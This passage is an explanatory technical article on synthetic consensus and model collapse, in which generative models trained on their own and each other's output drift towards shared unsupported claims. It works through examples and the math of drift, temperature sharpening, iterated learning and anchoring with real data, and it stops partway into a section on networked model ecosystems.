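# Synthetic consensus among generative models that learn from their own and each other's output

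## What synthetic consensus means and how the training loop works

A generative model is a computer program that learns from text, images or other data and produces new data of the same kind. People publish much of what these programs produce, and developers train new models on published material, so models increasingly learn from other models' output. Synthetic consensus is agreement among generative models on content that came from model output and that no outside evidence supports. Outside evidence means human observation, measurement or a proof that someone can check. Content with such support is called grounded. The phrase "synthetic consensus" is a description rather than an established term, and most of the relevant research uses other names, such as model collapse, knowledge collapse, homogenisation or self-consuming loops.

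Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, pointed out that a machine translation system that mines the web for examples will pick up its own output and reinforce its errors. Of the Tagalog–English material they had mined, 50.6% came from pages running an automatic translation module. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, raised the same concern about generated images, as did Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) about language models, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

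### A model as a probability distribution

A generative model learns a probability distribution, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the aim of training as finding settings, written θ, that bring the model's distribution close to the unknown distribution behind the observed data.

Language models deal in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of them are autoregressive. The program draws one token at a time, from left to right, and the odds for each token depend on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

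p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a footbridge opened in 1932. After the words "The footbridge opened in", a model might assign a 75% probability to 1912 and 25% to 1932 (treating a year as one token), then choose between them at random according to those probabilities.

These percentages come from maximum-likelihood training, in which developers adjust θ to make the training text as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of log p over all its tokens. Suppose the only texts about the footbridge are three pages that give 1912 and one that gives 1932. If q is the probability the model assigns to 1912, the part of the sum that depends on q is 3 log q + log(1 − q), which peaks at q = 0.75. The model therefore reproduces the proportions in its data. The sum doesn't depend on who wrote a page or whether the writer had checked the date.

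Temperature, written τ, changes the odds when the program draws from the model. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the odds stay at 75 to 25, and at τ = 0.5 they become 90 to 10. If a second model learned those new proportions and someone drew from it at the same temperature, 1912 would come up almost 99% of the time. Xie and Hu describe the general effect, in which low temperature removes rare content from the generated text that becomes the next model's training set.

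In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed published descriptions of large models and found that developers usually train them in similar stages. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large corpus, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to teach it particular behaviours or bring its answers closer to what people prefer. Later they update it, often with newer web data.

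Retrieval involves no training, so the settings θ don't change. When a question comes in, a search program finds documents that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input. The model then draws its answer given both the question and the documents.

### One invented claim, followed round the loop

The three wrong pages about the footbridge could come into being like this.

1. Someone asks model A for a short guide to the town. Model A's training data contain nothing about the bridge, so its probability is spread over the years in which towns tend to build footbridges. The draw happens to give 1912.
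2. The user puts the guide online. Nothing on the page marks the year as a guess.
3. The developer of model B collects the page along with billions of others and trains on it. One page may do little, but it makes 1912 somewhat more probable after those words. A travel site asks model B about the town, gets 1912, and publishes that. There are now two pages.
4. A third user puts the question to model C, which has a search tool. The search brings up both pages. Model C answers 1912, cites two sources, and the user posts the answer on a reference site.
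5. The next training set holds three pages for 1912 and one, by a local historian who had read the council minutes, for 1932.

A reader who treats the three pages as independent sources will be too confident in the year they give. Suppose the reader starts with a 10% belief in 1912, which is odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that a page is four times as likely to give that year if the year is right as if it is wrong. One page raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Three writers who had each gone to the archive would multiply the odds by four three times, giving 64 to 9, or about 88%. But the travel site and the reference site took 1912 from the guide and would have printed it whether or not it was true. Each therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the reader should stay at 31%. Even 31% is too high, because the guide's year was a guess with almost no connection to the bridge, so the reader's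 belief should stay close to the original 10%.

In practice, a copied page can add some evidence of its own. If an editor at the travel site had checked the year against a dated photograph, for example, that page's factor would be above 1. But maximum likelihood training treats checked and unchecked copies the same way, and a developer who removes exact duplicates will still keep three differently worded pages.

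Human readers can make the same mistake. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that pooled judgments depend on the judges' independence for their accuracy, and that readers may overrate agreement that only looks independent. The paper also uses the term "synthetic consensus", but for a false impression of public agreement that an operator deliberately creates with many AI-run personas. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes this as the illusion that "everyone is saying this". In the footbridge example, the agreement is among models rather than people, and no operator is needed. The two kinds of consensus can be connected, since an operator who floods the web with fabricated pages may also be supplying training data.

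### Two distances

Whether models agree is a separate question from whether they are right, so each needs its own measure. When the answer is a number, disagreement is how far the models' answers lie from their own average, and error is how far that average lies from the truth. Here are four groups of four models, all asked about the bridge that opened in 1932.

| Answers | Average | Typical distance from own average | Error of the average | How it might come about |
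|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, 1932, 1932, 1933 | 1932 | 0.7 years | none | All learned from accounts based on the council minutes |
| 1911, 1912, 1912, 1913 | 1912 | 0.7 years | 20 years | All learned from descendants of the invented guide |
| 1912, 1922, 1942, 1952 | 1932 | 16 years | none | Each learned from a differently garbled account |
| 1880, 1900, 1920, 1940 | 1910 | 22 years | 22 years | Each guessed |

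Models that are far apart can be accurate only as a group, when their errors cancel, as they do for the scattered models that average 1932. If every model were close to the truth, the models would also be close to each other, because the distance between two answers can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth. The average squared error of the individual models equals the squared error of their average plus their average squared distance from that average. This sum is 0 + 250 for the scattered group and 400 + 0.5 for the group clustered on 1912.

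So whether a fall in disagreement is good depends on where the models end up. The scattered group could close in on 1932, which would improve every member, or it could equally close in on 1912. A researcher who tracked only the distance between models would record nearly the same thing in both cases. Vu and colleagues define homogenisation as "shrinkage towards a global consensus", the point at which all models have the same expected settings. This definition covers only the distance between models. Free text has no obvious average, so researchers instead compare probability distributions or count the questions on which models give the same answer. They still need a separate measure of how close the models are to the correct answer.

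Synthetic consensus is easiest to detect in an experiment when it looks like the group clustered on 1912, with little disagreement and a large error. But the two distances do not show where the shared answer came from, and calling a shared error synthetic requires tracing it to model output. If a human author had printed 1912 in a guidebook in 1950, models that learned from the guidebook would agree on the same wrong year without any loop. Vu and colleagues found that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so these models would probably agree a good deal even if none had ever read another's output.

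Agreement is justified when it has a good basis, as when models all give 1932 because their sources go back to the council minutes. If model A had instead guessed 1932 by luck and the other models had learned it from A, the claim would be true but unsupported. That would also be synthetic consensus under the definition, and no measurement of error would reveal it.

### Model collapse and low diversity

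The nearest established term, model collapse, means something different. Shumailov and colleagues define it as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set, so that later models "mis-perceive reality". A generation is one round of training a model, sampling from it and passing the samples on. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, which contain rare content. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

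Other researchers define the term differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on the subject and identifies eight definitions. Three refer to error on real data that rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Another concerns how much a model gains from additional data. The remaining four concern the shape of the learned distribution: the variance shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, the tails disappear, or content appears that the real data never supported. The choice of definition can determine whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while a second team saw no collapse in the same figure because the error had stopped rising.

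All eight definitions compare a succession of models with real data, and none involves the distance between two models that exist at the same time. A single model can collapse in isolation, with no other model to agree with. Several fluent, varied models could also give the same false year for one footbridge while their average error on real text barely changed. The definition closest to synthetic consensus is the appearance of unsupported content, but it would also have to require that several models produce the same unsupported content. Knowledge collapse, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes as a continuous narrowing of ideas, is closer to a property of a whole population, although ideas can narrow around true content as well as false.

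Low diversity within one model is also distinct from synthetic consensus. If one model always answers 1912 and another always answers 1932, neither shows any variety, yet they disagree every time. The distance between two models' distributions is zero when each answers 1912 half the time and 1932 the other half, even though each model is as varied as two options allow.

### How output gets back into models

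Retraining, retrieval and conversation all carry output back, and they differ in speed and in how long the effect lasts.

Retraining changes the settings θ. It is slow, because a page cannot affect θ until the next training run. It also obscures where information came from, since a model that has learned the year 1912 can give it with no page to cite as the source. Developers also train models on synthetic data deliberately. Vu and colleagues report that the Phi models learned partly from synthetic "textbook" data.

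The page can affect a model's answers through retrieval as soon as a search engine has indexed it, but only when the search returns it. If the owner corrects the page, the effect stops, unless somebody has already published one of the answers.

In conversation, one model's message becomes part of another model's input, as when several AI agents share a task or one model reviews another's draft. Here too θ stays the same, and the influence lasts only as long as the text remains in the input. Once someone publishes the exchange or saves it as training data, it can also influence models through retrieval or retraining. An experiment in which unchanged models read each other's answers therefore provides direct evidence about retrieval or conversation, but only indirect evidence about retraining.

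### Replace, accumulate, subsample

The effect of retraining depends heavily on what else is in the training set. Researchers mainly use three rules for choosing this data. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 documents written by people, and each generation of models adds 1,000 synthetic ones.

Under *replace*, each new model trains only on the latest synthetic batch, so its training set has 1,000 documents, none of them real. Under *accumulate*, each new model trains on everything so far, which after nine synthetic batches is 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them real. Under *subsample*, the pool grows in the same way, but each model trains on a fixed-size random draw of 1,000 documents, about 100 of which are real after nine batches. The training data is then about 90% synthetic under both accumulate and subsample, but accumulate includes about ten times as many real documents.

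Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replace with accumulate and argued that accumulate is more realistic because training sets have grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, agreed that replace is unrealistic, because nobody deletes the old web after training a model. They also doubted accumulate, because it requires ever more computing power, and introduced subsample as a compromise.

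Vu and colleagues also think subsampling matches practice best, but their version reuses the initial data at every update and gives the new synthetic data a chosen weight. If that weight is constant, the share of real data stays constant too. In the version that Kazdan and colleagues study, the share of real data shrinks towards zero, so a result for one version may not hold for the other.

In these basic versions of the rules, no new human data arrive after the start. Vu and colleagues say they left such data out to keep the analysis simple. A system of models that receives no new information from outside is called a closed loop. The web is not a closed loop, because people keep writing, measuring and photographing.

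## Theory of one model trained on its own output

The simplest closed loop is a single line of models, each trained on samples from the one before, so agreement here means that a model gives the same version of a claim every time someone asks. Two separate lines could each reach this kind of agreement and still contradict each other, depending on what caused the agreement in each line.

### Drift

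Suppose 100 pages give a year for the footbridge, and 10 of them give 1912. A model trained by maximum likelihood learns the 10% share exactly. Under the replace rule, the developer samples 100 new pages from this model and trains the next one on those alone. Each new page gives 1912 with probability 10%, so the expected number is 10, but the standard deviation is 3 and the actual number might well be 13. If it is 13, the next model gives 1912 with probability 13%, and the share has no tendency to return to 10%. Drift is this random change in the share caused by training on finite samples.

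If a version's share is p in one generation and n is the number of pages, its share in the next generation has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The share can stop changing permanently only at 0 or 1, because a model never produces a version that was absent from its training pages. Any other share has some chance of jumping to 0 or 1 in a single generation, so one version eventually becomes universal. The expected share of 1912 stays at 10% in every generation, and its final share is either 0 or 1, so 1912 becomes universal with probability 10%. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple language model that sets the probability of each next token to its frequency after the same context. With any number of versions, each becomes universal with a probability equal to its starting share.

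Expected variety shrinks at a steady rate. We can measure variety as the chance that two pages picked at random disagree, which is 2p(1 − p), or 18% at the start. If two picks from a new batch can land on the same page, they do so with probability 1/n, and then they cannot disagree. Otherwise the two pages are independent draws from the previous model, so they disagree as often as two pages picked the same way from the previous batch. Each generation therefore multiplies expected variety by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, expected variety after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its starting value.

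For this example, the bounds that Seddik and colleagues derived put the average time to unanimity between 37 and about 1,800 generations. Population geneticists call the same process the Wright–Fisher model, and their usual approximation gives about 65 generations. The simulations by Seddik and colleagues also suggest a time proportional to n, near the lower bound. Here n is the number of pages on this one question rather than the size of the whole training set, so drift can be quick for obscure subjects even when the training set is enormous. Rare versions are especially likely to be lost. A version that appears on only one page out of 100 has a 37% chance of missing from the next batch, which is how the tails disappear in early model collapse.

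Under drift, an answer's chance of becoming universal depends on its starting share of pages, regardless of whether it is true. Suppose a thousand unrelated questions each have a false answer on 10% of their pages. About 100 of the false answers would become universal and the other 900 would vanish. The model would go from being wrong 10% of the time on every question to being wrong every time on about 100 of them. A researcher who tracked only average accuracy would miss this change, because the average would still be about 90%.

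Drift also does not make separate lines agree more often. If two models both start with a 10% share for 1912, their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Once both lines have become unanimous, each has settled on 1912 with probability 10%, independently of the other, so the chance that they match is still 82%. This calculation does not apply to models that train on each other's output, because they share a pool of pages.

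#### The same result for a Gaussian

Numerical data behave similarly. Suppose a developer fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to n numbers, draws n new numbers from it, and fits again. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance from squared distances to the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average, the new variance is therefore (1 − 1/n) times the old one, the same factor as before. With n = 100, the expected variance also falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

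Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that with a fixed sample size the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Both results hold because the changes multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per generation on average, which leaves a typical run with roughly 37% of its original variance after n generations. The expected variance stays constant because a few runs reach very large variances.

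Meanwhile, the model's mean drifts. Each generation adds a sampling error with an expected variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the original variance. After 100 generations with n = 100, the root-mean-square distance between the model's mean and the true mean is σ, one original standard deviation. A typical run therefore ends with a narrow distribution around the wrong value, much like the four models that clustered on 1912.

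Larger samples slow this down. If n is the sample size in each generation, Ott's exact condition is that the variance shrinks to zero if the sum of 1/n over all generations is infinite, but need not if the sum is finite. The sum is infinite when successive generations use samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on, so the variance eventually shrinks to zero. But the typical variance would still be about 87% of its original value after a million generations, so the limit has little practical meaning in this case.

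### Sharpening

Drift becomes negligible when many pages cover a claim, but the effect of temperature does not depend on the number of pages. Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 raises the odds of one version against another to the power 1/τ in every generation, so after k generations the original odds are raised to the power (1/τ)ᵏ.

If τ = 0.8 and a version starts with a 60% share, its odds are 1.5 to 1. After one generation, the odds are 1.5 to the power 1.25, or about 1.66 to 1, and the share is 62.4%. After five generations, the exponent is 3.05 and the share is about 78%. After ten, the exponent is 9.3 and the share is about 98%.

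With 100 pages, drift would at first be stronger than sharpening, because it typically moves a 60% share by about 4.9 points per generation while sharpening moves it by 2.4. With 10,000 pages, drift typically moves the share by only 0.5 points and would take thousands of generations to produce unanimity on its own, while sharpening would still take about ten.

Sharpening also makes separate lines agree. Two models that both start at 60% give matching answers 52% of the time. After ten generations at τ = 0.8, they match about 96% of the time without any contact between them, because the version that starts ahead wins in both lines. If the correct year starts with a 10% share, it falls to about 0.1% within five generations. Under drift, it would have had a 10% chance of becoming universal. A temperature above 1 moves all shares towards equality, which increases the share of poorly supported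 versions.

These figures rest on a simplification. The program applies temperature to each token as it draws it, and one claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose 60% of pages give 1932 and 40% give 1912. The pages with 1932 open in three different ways, each used by 20% of all pages, while the pages with 1912 all open the same way. The program draws the opening word before the year, and low temperature favours the opening that leads to 1912 because it is twice as likely as any other. At τ = 0.8, the share of 1932 drops from 60% to 27% after five generations and to under 1% after ten. The most common wording becomes dominant even though it carried the less common claim. If copies of a generated guide tend to keep its phrasing while independent writers each use their own, low temperature could favour the copies for this reason alone.

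### A shared prior

The models so far learn only frequencies. Actual learning methods also have biases that let them learn some patterns from less evidence than others. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied the effect of such biases when each learner learns from the one before. Their subject was human language, which children learn from people who once learned it themselves.

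Each learner begins with a prior, P(h), which gives the probability of every hypothesis h before any data arrive. After seeing data d, the learner uses Bayes' rule to work out the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The learner then draws one hypothesis at random according to these posterior probabilities and uses it to produce the only data the next learner sees. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner far down the chain draws hypothesis h approaches P(h), whatever the first learner saw.

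The prior reproduces itself from one learner to the next. Suppose a learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability P(h). It then produces data d with probability P(d), the sum of P(d | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The probability that the next learner picks h is the sum of P(h | d) × P(d) over all possible data. By Bayes' rule each term equals P(d | h) × P(h), and since the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to one, the total is P(h). Convergence to the prior follows from a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one. If a finite chain can get from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, it approaches a single stable distribution from any starting point. Here that distribution is the prior. The influence of the first data fades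 because they enter the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior again.

In the footbridge example, suppose every learner has an 80% prior for 1912 and 20% for 1932, and learns from one page, which has a 90% probability of giving the year its writer believes and a 10% probability of giving the other. A learner who reads 1912 ends up 97% confident in it, while one who reads 1932 still gives 1912 a probability of 31%. If the first learner holds the correct year, 1932, the probability that the next learner holds 1912 is 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 31%, or about 37%. The probability of holding 1912 reaches 77% after five generations and levels off at 80%. Had the first learner held 1912, it would have fallen from 100% to the same 80%. With more pages per learner, the chain would take longer to level off, but would still do so at 80%.

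Learners with the same prior will therefore end up with the same distribution, even if their chains started from contradictory evidence and never exchanged data. By then, neither chain contains any evidence about this bridge. The distance between the two distributions is zero, but individual answers match only 68% of the time because each chain still gives 1932 in a fifth of cases. If the prior for 1912 were 99%, the answers would match 98% of the time.

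A prior can still contain knowledge. Griffiths and Kalish use the term for everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including data from other domains. A learner might lean towards 1912 because most bridges of this type date from around then, though this one may not. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is presumably its architecture and training procedure. If the developer starts every generation from the same pretrained model, the prior would also include everything that model learned in pretraining.

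The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and use the correct model of how pages are generated, including the 10% error rate. It also requires that every hypothesis be reachable from every other. The drift example doesn't meet this requirement because a version that has vanished can never return, so the starting share continues to affect the outcome.

The theorem's most important assumption is that learners draw from their posterior. Developers do not train models this way, and the result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome then depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior. In the footbridge example, a learner who picks the most probable year accepts the year on the page. Each page is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, so the chain spends half its time on each year and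 the prior has no effect. But if pages were wrong 25% of the time, 1912 would remain the more probable year (at 57%) even after a page that gives 1932. Every learner would then choose 1912, turning an 80% leaning into unanimity. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that similar models drift towards similar leanings, but it can't be used to predict how far a given set of models would go.

### Real data as an anchor

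All three processes depend on the developer discarding the original data. Suppose instead that every training set contains all the real data plus some output from the latest model, with λ synthetic items for each real one. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that retraining is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Retraining is stable if a model that starts close enough to θ*, the settings that fit the real data best, moves back towards θ* with each round. The distance between the model's distribution at θ* and the real one is ε, which is zero if the model can represent the data perfectly. The number α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the settings move away from θ*, and L measures how much that sharpness can vary from one data point to another. A model that represents its data poorly has a larger ε, so its training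 set must contain less synthetic data for retraining to be stable. With ε = 0, the condition is λ < 1/2, which means that less than a third of the training set may be synthetic, and at λ = 1/4 each round reduces the remaining distance to θ* to a third or less.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the model only estimates an average, the new estimate is (real average + λ × old estimate)/(1 + λ), so each round multiplies the error by λ/(1 + λ). This factor is below 1 for any finite λ. Even with a training set that is 90% synthetic (λ = 9), the error would shrink by 10% per round. One of the image models that Bertrand and colleagues tested also remained stable at λ = 1. When no real data remain, λ is infinite and the process is no longer stable. The same paper proves that a Gaussian retrained only on its own samples loses all its variance.

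The theorem assumes a smooth peak at θ* and unlimited samples, and its guarantee covers only models that start near θ*. For finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues assume that one round of retraining produces a model close to the one unlimited data would produce, and conclude that the model stays near θ*. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised them for assuming this error bound rather than deriving it, and derived the errors for a simplified image generator. With no real data, their bound keeps growing unless the training sets grow as the fourth power of the number of generations. With a fixed amount of real data, adding synthetic data raises the bound up to a threshold and lowers it after that.

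#### The number of real pages and their share

How much real data is enough depends on what it has to counteract. Take drift first, and let every training set contain N real pages and n pages sampled from the latest model. The share of a claim still moves at random, but the real pages pull it back each time. If s = n/(N + n) is the synthetic share, the variance v of the claim's share around its value p in the real pages settles where

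v = s² × (v + p(1 − p)/n)

at most. Solving this gives v = p(1 − p) × n/(N(N + 2n)), which never exceeds p(1 − p)/(2N) however large n becomes. With 100 real pages and a 10% claim, the standard deviation stays below about 2.1 points even if synthetic pages outnumber real ones a thousand to one. Seddik and colleagues likewise found that expected variety stays near its original value when there are many real samples, even if there are far more synthetic ones. They nevertheless recommend much less synthetic data than real, because their upper bound on the total movement of the distribution grows quickly with n. An upper bound can be far above the actual movement, and for a single claim it evidently is.

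Sharpening pushes in the same direction every time, and its effect depends on the proportion of real data. Suppose 60% of the real pages give one version and the developer samples at τ = 0.8 from a model trained on plenty of data. If half of each training set is real, that version's share settles at about 63%. If only a tenth is real, the share settles at about 92%, whether that tenth contains a thousand pages or a billion.

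Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, obtained a general bound that shows the same dependence. If r is the real share and each generation introduces an error of similar size, the accumulated error after i generations is proportional to

(1 − (1 − r)ⁱ)/r

This is the sum 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, with i terms, because each generation passes on only the synthetic fraction of the error it received. At r = 10% the factor is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. As r approaches zero the factor approaches i, so errors accumulate without limit. The bound also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, which means that changing one real example has little effect on the output of later generations. A model that magnified such changes could go wrong even with a constant supply of real data.

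#### The π²/6 bound for accumulated data

Under the accumulate rule, random error stays bounded even though the real share falls towards zero. A simple average shows why.

The first model averages n real items, and its estimate has an error variance V. The developer samples n items from it, trains the second model on all 2n items, and continues. Write m(G) for the estimate in generation G, which is the average of G equal batches. The newest batch comes from the previous model, so its own average is m(G−1) + e, where e is a sampling error with variance V. Then

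m(G) = [(G − 1) × m(G−1) + m(G−1) + e] / G = m(G−1) + e/G

Apart from its sampling error, the new batch only repeats the average of the data already there, and it makes up just 1/G of the total. Generation G therefore adds V/G² to the error variance, and the total is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) < V × π²/6 ≈ 1.645 V

The infinite series adds up to π²/6. Under the replace rule, each new estimate is m(G−1) + e, and its variance is G × V. After 100 generations, the variance has grown by a factor of 100, compared with 1.63 under accumulation.

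Gerstgrasser and colleagues first obtained the bound for linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same series applies to a wide class of statistical models when samples are large. The class includes logistic regression, whose many-category version resembles the last layer of a language model. In terms of efficiency, their result means that a model trained on accumulated data does at least as well as one trained on 6/π², or 61%, of the real data alone. For example, 1,000 real documents plus the accumulated synthetic data would be at least as useful as about 608 real documents alone.

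The same arithmetic applies to a claim's share, and accumulation nearly stops its drift. In generation G, expected variety is multiplied by (1 − 1/(nG²)). With n = 100, the total loss over any number of generations is below 1%, compared with 63% in the first 100 generations under the replace rule.

The general result assumes that the real data come from a distribution the model can represent, that the synthetic data are sampled from the fitted distribution without alteration, and that the batches are large and equal in size. Dey and Donoho also treat the inputs to the final layer as fixed, whereas a developer who trains a new language model usually changes the earlier layers too.

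Low temperature breaks the requirement that sampling leave the distribution unaltered. If every batch is off by an amount b in the same direction, generation G adds b/G to the error, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit. In the earlier example of a 60% version at τ = 0.8, the share would be about 66% after ten accumulated batches and 75% after a hundred, compared with 98% after ten under the replace rule. Accumulation therefore greatly delays sharpening, but the share would still approach 100% eventually.

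Dey and Donoho could not find an exact formula for the subsample rule. They simulated a million runs of 100 generations. The error levelled off somewhat above the π²/6 line, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped growing or was still rising very slowly. Seddik and colleagues simulated a language model that learned from only ten samples per generation, drawn at random from the real data and the output of all earlier models. Only one of 100 runs had become unanimous after 500 generations. When they drew samples only from a fixed number of recent models, the runs took longer to become unanimous than under the replace rule, but they still did eventually.

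To anchor a model by holding the real share of its data constant, the developer has to know which pages are real, which is difficult once generated pages are mixed in. Accumulation only requires keeping the old data. Both methods keep the model close to the real data, including its errors. If 40% of the pages that people wrote about the footbridge had copied 1912 from an old guidebook, a well-anchored model would keep giving 1912 about 40% of the time.

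## Theory of several models trained on each other's output

When developers collect training data from web text written partly by many models, each model's output enters the others' training sets. The models' random errors then mix, and the models can drift as a group.

### A consensus that wanders

Suppose ten models each estimate the same number, whose true value is 0. Each model produces data by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its estimate. In every generation, each model's developer collects 100 new draws, ten from each model, and uses their average as the model's new estimate. No developer uses real data after the start.

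For every developer, the expected average of those 100 draws is the average of the ten old estimates. Each new estimate therefore equals this common value plus a sampling error. The error is the average of 100 independent noise terms with variance 1, so its variance is 1/100 and its standard deviation is 0.1. Each model typically stays about 0.1 from the common value, and two models typically differ by about 0.14, however long the process runs.

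The common value also moves. The average of the ten new estimates equals the old average plus the average of ten independent sampling errors, which has a variance of 1/100 ÷ 10, or 1/1000. Each generation adds another random step with this variance, and nothing pulls the group back toward the truth. The steps are independent, so their variances add up to 1 after 1,000 generations. The group is then typically 1 away from the truth, about seven times the typical distance between two of its members.

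Ten models that each trained only on their own output would do worse. Each would take steps of variance 1/100, and after 1,000 generations it would typically be 3.2 from the truth and 4.5 from any other model. Exchanging data cuts the error by about two-thirds and the disagreement by about 97%. Disagreement is therefore a fair guide to the error of isolated models, but it badly understates the error of models that exchange data.

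These figures assume that every developer collects different draws. If all ten used the same 100, they would make the same sampling error and end up with identical models. The errors would no longer partly cancel, so the variance of the common value would grow by 1/100 per generation, and the value would typically be 1 away from the truth after only 100 generations.

Now let each developer replace ten of the 100 draws with fresh real data, which also have a standard deviation of 1. The other 90 still come evenly from the ten models. If the group's common value is x, the expected new estimate is 0.9x, because the real draws average 0. The group loses 10% of its error in each generation and gains a new random step, so the variance v of its error settles where

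v = 0.9² × v + 1/1000

This gives v = 1/190, or a typical error of 0.07. The models differ from their common value by about 0.1, as they did without real data, because each still averages 100 noisy draws.

Even one developer with real data helps considerably. If nine developers use only synthetic data and the tenth uses 10% real data, the real data remove only 1% of the group's error per generation, but this is enough to hold the typical error at 0.22. It also matters whether the real data are fresh. If all ten developers keep reusing the same ten real items, the group settles around the average of those items, which is typically 0.32 from the truth.

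### Pooling incomplete evidence

Vu and colleagues analysed developers who reuse their original real data in every generation. Each developer trains on a private dataset, a public dataset that all developers share, and a common pool of new output from every model. The models are linear regressions, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of input features, and the settings θ are those weights. The synthetic pool gets a share s of the training weight, and the real data gets the remaining 1 − s.

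Put the settings of all the models in one long column, θₜ, and the settings that each real dataset would give on its own in another column, r. If the training weights stay constant, then

θₜ = P r + Q θₜ₋₁ + sampling error

The matrix P contains the models' weights on the real datasets. The matrix Q averages the previous generation of models and scales down the result to make room for the real data. It follows that the expected settings are Mₜ r, where

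Mₜ = P + Q Mₜ₋₁

Each row of Mₜ shows how much one model's expected settings depend on each real dataset.

For example, two developers might have private datasets of equal size, no public data and a single number to estimate. Each new estimate is (1 − s) times the average of the developer's own real data, plus s times the average of the two previous estimates. The rows of Mₜ start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). With s = 1/2, they become (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) after one generation and then stay there. A quarter of the weight in each model's expected estimate then comes from a dataset its developer has never seen. With s = 0.9, the rows become (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55).

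Homogenisation is complete when the rows are identical, so that all models have the same expected settings. In this example, that happens at s = 1, when the developers drop their real data. But if both developers had only the public dataset, the rows would be identical at any s, since each would put all its weight on that dataset. Identical rows can therefore occur because developers have the same data, as well as because they drop their real data.

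When s is below 1, each generation passes on only part of the old random error, so the total levels off. When s = 1, the models all fit the same pool, so they are identical from the first generation on, and the variance of their shared error grows by the same amount each generation. In general, the error levels off if the spectral radius of Q is below 1. The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest factor per step, in the long run, by which repeated multiplication by the matrix stretches or shrinks a column of numbers.

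Exchange can also remove bias. Suppose an input feature has a true weight of 5, and model B's real data reflect this. The feature never varies in model A's real data, so those data contain no information about its weight, and the fitting rule sets it to 0. Let s = 1/2, and let the feature vary in the synthetic data. In the first generation, A's weight becomes 2.5, the average of the two old weights. B combines this average with its real data and gets 3.75, so B becomes less accurate. But B's real data move its weight back towards 5 in every later generation, and A's weight follows. After ten generations the weights are 4.81 for A and 4.91 for B, and both continue to approach 5.

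At s = 1, both models would have moved to 2.5 and then drifted from there at random. They would have exactly the same weight, about half the true one.

Vu and colleagues proved more generally that the bias after t generations is the initial bias multiplied t times by Q, so it vanishes if the spectral radius of Q is below 1 and the combined training data cover every feature. They also calculated the long-run accuracy of four models in a 15-dimensional problem where each private dataset covered only five dimensions. The models did best overall with equal weight on real and synthetic data, and equal weight on private and public data.

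The proof assumes that all the real datasets follow the same true θ. Model A lacked information about the feature, but its data did not contradict B's. If A's real data had wrongly put the weight at 0, the models would have settled at 1.25 and 3.75, and B would have been permanently worse off.

### Conflicting real data

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, allow for such conflicts. They represent the models as points in an interaction graph, with an arrow from model j to model i if i trains on j's output. The weight wᵢⱼ is the fraction of i's synthetic data that comes from j, so the weights of the arrows into each model sum to one. Each model i also has its own source of real data, and λᵢ is its ratio of synthetic to real data.

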